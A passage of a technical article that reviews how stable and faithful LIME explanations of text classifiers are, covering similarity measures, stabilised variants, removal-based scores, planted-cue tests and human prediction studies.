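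$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the error is 0.003 for 5,000 copies and 0.006 for 1,000. This hardly matters for a word with a weight of 0.2. But a 230-word review has many words whose weights are within 0.003 of each other, and their order will change from run to run.

### How to compare two explanations

Whether such reshuffling counts as instability depends on the measure of similarity. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives the example of a patient who reports heartburn, choking and vomiting. Changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in the text left "heartburn" by far the most important word but moved "choking" from fourth place to second. The two explanations were 90% similar according to a weighted Jaccard index, which measures how much the two sets of words overlap and counts heavily weighted words more.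 They were 72% similar without the weighting, and 10% similar according to a measure that the paper calls Kendall's tau.

The 10% is partly due to how the paper defines Kendall's tau. The published formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words. If the first of five words moves to the end, every position changes and the similarity is zero. The usual version counts pairs of words in reversed order, and only four of the ten pairs would be reversed in this example.

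Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, searched for small edits to a text that would push the similarity between the original and new explanations below a threshold without changing DistilBERT's prediction. With a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded on all of the gender-bias texts when similarity was measured with their version of Kendall's tau, on 88% with the plain Jaccard index and on none with the weighted Jaccard index. When they gave partial credit for synonyms, the plain Jaccard figure fell to zero. Without that credit, replacing "vomit" with "puked" counts as a change in the explanation because "vomit" is no longer in the text.

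Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, propose measuring instability by the smallest number of edits that changes an explanation substantially. In one of their texts, about dogs that fetch tennis balls, a single edit, replacing "play" with "toy", moved "tennis" from seventh place to first and raised its weight from 0.04 to 3.04.

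However, "while i toy tennis" is not normal English, and the classifier may really depend more on "tennis" in the edited text. LIME's new explanation could then be correct. Tests that edit the text measure the instability of LIME and of the classifier together. Rerunning LIME on the same text with a new random seed (the number that determines which masks it draws) measures LIME's instability alone.

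### Stabilised versions of LIME

*S-LIME* (2021) addresses sampling noise by using a statistical hypothesis test to decide whether it has enough altered copies to choose the same words again, and it generates more if not. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that BayLIME replaces the surrogate with a Bayesian linear regression. Such a regression combines the sampled outputs with a prior expectation about the weights. If the prior is centred on zero, as it was in that paper's experiments, it pulls the weights towards zero much as ridge regression does. A more specific prior would make runs agree by pulling them all towards the same values, even if those values were wrong.

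*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces LIME's instability to its distance weights. The tests used images, with a bandwidth of 0.25 and a distance based on the number of hidden patches. For an image with 20 patches, a copy with one patch hidden gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy with half of them hidden gets about $10^{-70}$. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and pushes the explanation towards zero. Explanations from two runs with 16,384 samples each had a Jaccard similarity below 0.4.

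Their remedy is to draw copies close to the original more often instead of drawing them evenly and then discounting the distant ones. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each patch independently with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and counts all copies equally. It converges to the same weights as LIME but needs far fewer samples. The benefit for text is probably smaller. The LIME library's default settings for text give a copy missing half of its words a weight of 0.50, so vanishing weights can't explain much of the instability on long reviews.

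Tan and colleagues also offer versions that sample from a continuous distribution around the input, so they need no replacement value. For text, that would mean adding noise to embeddings, which produces vectors that don't match any word.

*S-LIME* lists three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings, and variability in the black box itself. More samples, or better-placed ones, reduce only the uncertainty from sampling. Stable results also don't show that an explanation is accurate. If the replacement token scores as high as "good", every run on "the good film" will give "good" a weight of zero, and a method that always named the first word of a text would be perfectly stable.

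### Scores based on removing words

The most common tests of faithfulness remove words in the order in which an explanation ranks them. Let $x_{-l}$ be the text without its $l$ top-ranked words and $x_{+l}$ the text with only those words. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define two scores for a text of $L$ words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\right],$$

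$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\right].$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the classifier's output drops when the important words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the output barely drops when only those words are kept. Some studies use only a few removal levels, such as Hase and colleagues, who average over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

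For "not bad", the toy classifier gives 0.9 for the whole text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.5 for the empty text. Ranking "not" first gives a comprehensiveness of $(0 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.4$ and a sufficiency of $(0.4 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.3$. Ranking "bad" first gives 0.3 and 0.4, which is worse on both. Both scores depend only on how the explanation ranks the words, so an explanation with weights of 0.35 and 0.05 scores the same as one with 0.26 and −0.04.

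Both scores depend on the classifier's outputs for texts with words removed, and LIME fits its surrogate to the same kind of output. If the classifier is linear in the mask and the test removes words the same way LIME does, removing the top $l$ words lowers the output by the sum of their LIME weights, so ranking words by LIME weight gives the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Changing how a test removes words can reverse its result, even when the classifier and the explanation stay the same. For example, an explanation of the averaging classifier might rank "good" first in "the good film". Comprehensiveness is then 0.5 if the test replaces removed words with a token that scores 0, but −0.5 if the token scores 2.

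Zhou and Shah took this circularity to its conclusion. If a high score means a good explanation, they argue, one can simply search for the ranking with the highest score. They did so for a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, deleting words outright and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
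| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME comes closest to the optimum, but part of its lead over integrated gradients comes from running the classifier on texts with missing words, which integrated gradients never does. Removing one word at a time is by definition the best possible method on two other measures, one of which checks whether removing the top word changes the predicted label. The method does worse in the table because, like leave-one-out attribution on passages, it misses words that repeat the same evidence.

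The scores still provide some information. The rankings from the direct search also did well on average on other removal measures and were competitive in tests with known answers, and Zhou and Shah recommend using them. But a high removal score is weak evidence that a method's explanations would remain accurate if words were removed in a different way.

Two papers from 2026 still use these scores to judge explanations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* tests whether reducing a classifier's bias affects the faithfulness of its explanations. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* measures how removing attention layers from large language models affects LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. It uses these two methods partly because earlier work had found their explanations more comprehensive than attention-based ones, so a removal score influenced both the choice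 of methods and their evaluation.

A broader set of measures can change the ranking. *DeepFaith* (2025) used ten faithfulness measures. For a transformer trained on IMDb reviews, integrated gradients had a better average rank than LIME (5.6 versus 6.8). For an LSTM that classified news articles, LIME was slightly ahead of integrated gradients (4.6 versus 4.9).

### Planted cues

A test avoids the circularity if the correct explanation is known in advance, but in early comparisons it wasn't. According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, Atanasova and colleagues showed in 2020 that coherent explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision. Their study and others each used a different proxy for the correct explanation, and according to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, they recommended different methods.

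*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* instead planted cues in the training data. The researchers added two new tokens, "#0" and "#1", to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, enlarging each dataset by 20%. In the simplest version, either token alone determined the label. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In a third version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label.

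The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the cue, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained without the cue were right 50% of the time. The table shows the share of the cue's tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT. Each range covers two collections of film reviews and one of toxic comments.

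| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, mask symbol | 0.93–0.99 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |

LIME nearly always found a single planted token, but when two planted tokens worked together, it often missed one. Its score of 0.59 is not much better than it would get by finding one token of each pair every time. Using 3,000 altered texts instead of 1,000 raised its score for a token in context by only 0.01 or 0.02, so LIME was converging on incomplete explanations.

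Replacing words worked better on average than deleting them, and the unknown-word token usually worked better as a replacement than the mask symbol. The paper suggests that the token did better because BERT's training as a classifier had included it but not the mask symbol.

The gradient norm was less successful on an LSTM, where it scored only 0.50 to 0.56 for two-token cues, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for LIME. Results also depended on how the gradient was reduced to a single number. The mean of its coordinates, which depends on the choice of axes, scored at most 0.46 on BERT. Another study, citing Atanasova and colleagues, had used this mean, which found planted single tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

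Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, applied this kind of test to a language model. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured how much of each explanation's weight fell on that word. They also built a second version of the model that followed the rule more reliably but did worse at other tasks.

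| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores of LIME and KernelSHAP to the model's non-linearity. But a linear surrogate can represent a rule about one word exactly, so other causes seem at least as likely. LIME may have had too few samples. It also gives weight to words that affect the output only when the trigger is missing. Removing one ordinary word at a time avoids this because the trigger always stays in the prompt.

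Every method scores low on the first version, which suggests that the model did not follow the intended rule closely enough for the correct explanation to be known. Even a successful test of this kind shows only that a method can find cues like the planted ones. A classifier that responds to a text's general tone may be harder to explain.

### Agreement with the words people mark

Many studies, including the comparison of LIME-LLM with integrated gradients, score explanations by their agreement with words that people have marked. These scores measure only plausibility, and they can mislead when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. For example, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes BERT classifiers that learned to largely ignore the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

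Suppose a classifier that relies only on the numerical rating correctly labels "Dull and lifeless, 3 out of 10" as negative, and people have marked "dull" and "lifeless" as the words that justify the label. An accurate explanation gives all the weight to the four words of the rating. Measured against the human marks, its ROC-AUC is 0.1, while random weights would average 0.5. A program that highlights negative words from a dictionary gets a perfect 1.0 without running the classifier.

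The words people mark as important are more useful for finding faults in a classifier than for grading explanations. If an explanation differs from those marks but other tests support it, the classifier may have a fault, such as relying on ratings or email headers.

### Can people predict what the classifier will do?

The 2016 experiments with LIME showed that people could use explanations to choose between classifiers and to repair one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used a more general test, in which people had to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected more than 2,100 answers about two neural classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicted income from personal records.

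In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In another version, participants saw an input and the classifier's prediction, and predicted its output after the input was edited. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

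Hase and Bansal removed several ways to score well without understanding the classifier. They kept the explained examples separate from the test items, because a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, which reveals the answer. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help. Participants also had to answer every item. The earlier study in which people predicted better with Anchors rules lacked the last two controls.

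| Explanation | Change on film reviews, in points | Change on personal records, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Path to the decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| Similar known examples | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| All four combined | +3.80 | +0.33 |

Before seeing explanations, participants were right 62.67% of the time on film reviews and 70.74% on personal records. Only LIME's gain on personal records was statistically significant. For LIME on film reviews, the 95% confidence interval ran from about −9 to +11 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

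A plausible reason for the difference is that every personal record has the same features, so someone who learns from one record how the classifier treats age can apply this to the next. But most of the words in a new review are different, and knowing the weight for "dull" is little help in predicting how the classifier treats "tedious".

A later study, *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), also found no clear benefit on text. Workers saw 40 film reviews with explanations, then guessed the model's output on 20 others without them. They were right 68.0% of the time after LIME explanations, 69.0% after attention-based ones and 75.0% after random ones. The paper suggests letting people query the model with their own inputs.

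*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites one study in which explanations helped people predict a text classifier's output, but the participants saw only the explanations. The study therefore tested whether an explanation conveys the prediction it belongs to, not whether people can use it on new texts. Tests in real settings, such as a hospital, would be more informative, but Madsen and colleagues note that researchers in this field rarely run them.

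The words in an explanation also have to be legible. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) reported that standard LIME and SHAP plots garble Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which run from right to left. The plots draw letters in the wrong order and break the joins between them. Zia and Malik ran text-recognition software on the labels for 200 words in each language and found character error rates between 0.820 and 0.979, where 0 would be perfect. A common workaround raised the rate for Urdu to 0.998. A 2026 update to the plotting library fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian, but it made the workaround reverse the text in all four languages. The weights were correct throughout.

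### Checks a user can make

The easiest check is how closely the surrogate fits the classifier. Users should report the R-squared and also compare the two models' predictions for the full text, because a surrogate can fit the altered copies fairly well and still be far off on the original. The R-squared is best calculated on new altered copies, since with 200 words and 1,000 copies, even an ordinary linear fit to random numbers would have an R-squared of about 0.2 on the copies used to fit it.

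Repeating the explanation with five or ten random seeds shows how much each word's weight varies. Words whose ranges overlap are effectively tied. If the top words keep changing, the user needs more perturbed copies of the text, and long texts may need more than the default 5,000.

Other settings need separate tests, because changing only the seed can't reveal a bias that all the runs share. Changing the bandwidth requires no new queries. It affects only the weighting in the fit, so users can refit the same classifier outputs at, say, 10, 25 and 100 on the library's scale. Changing the replacement token does require new queries. Testing five seeds with each of three options, such as the mask symbol, the unknown-word token and plain deletion, takes 75,000 queries at the default sample size. If the sign of a word's weight depends on the bandwidth or the token, it would be honest to report both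 results with their settings.

Users can test an explanation without a surrogate by deleting words from the text and running the classifier again. Deleting each of the top ten words in turn takes ten queries, and deleting every pair of them takes another 45. If the effect of removing a pair is far from the sum of the two separate effects, the words interact, and their individual weights are a poor guide. Deleting a few words with low weights provides a comparison.

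Edits that leave a natural sentence are the most informative. If a classifier seems to rely on "3 out of 10", changing the rating to "8 out of 10" should change its output, while rewriting the rest of the review should not. The developer with conflicting results for "eastwood" could replace the name with another director's and add it to several other reviews. If the output hardly changes in either case, the classifier isn't relying on the name in those reviews, even if an explanation gives it a large weight.
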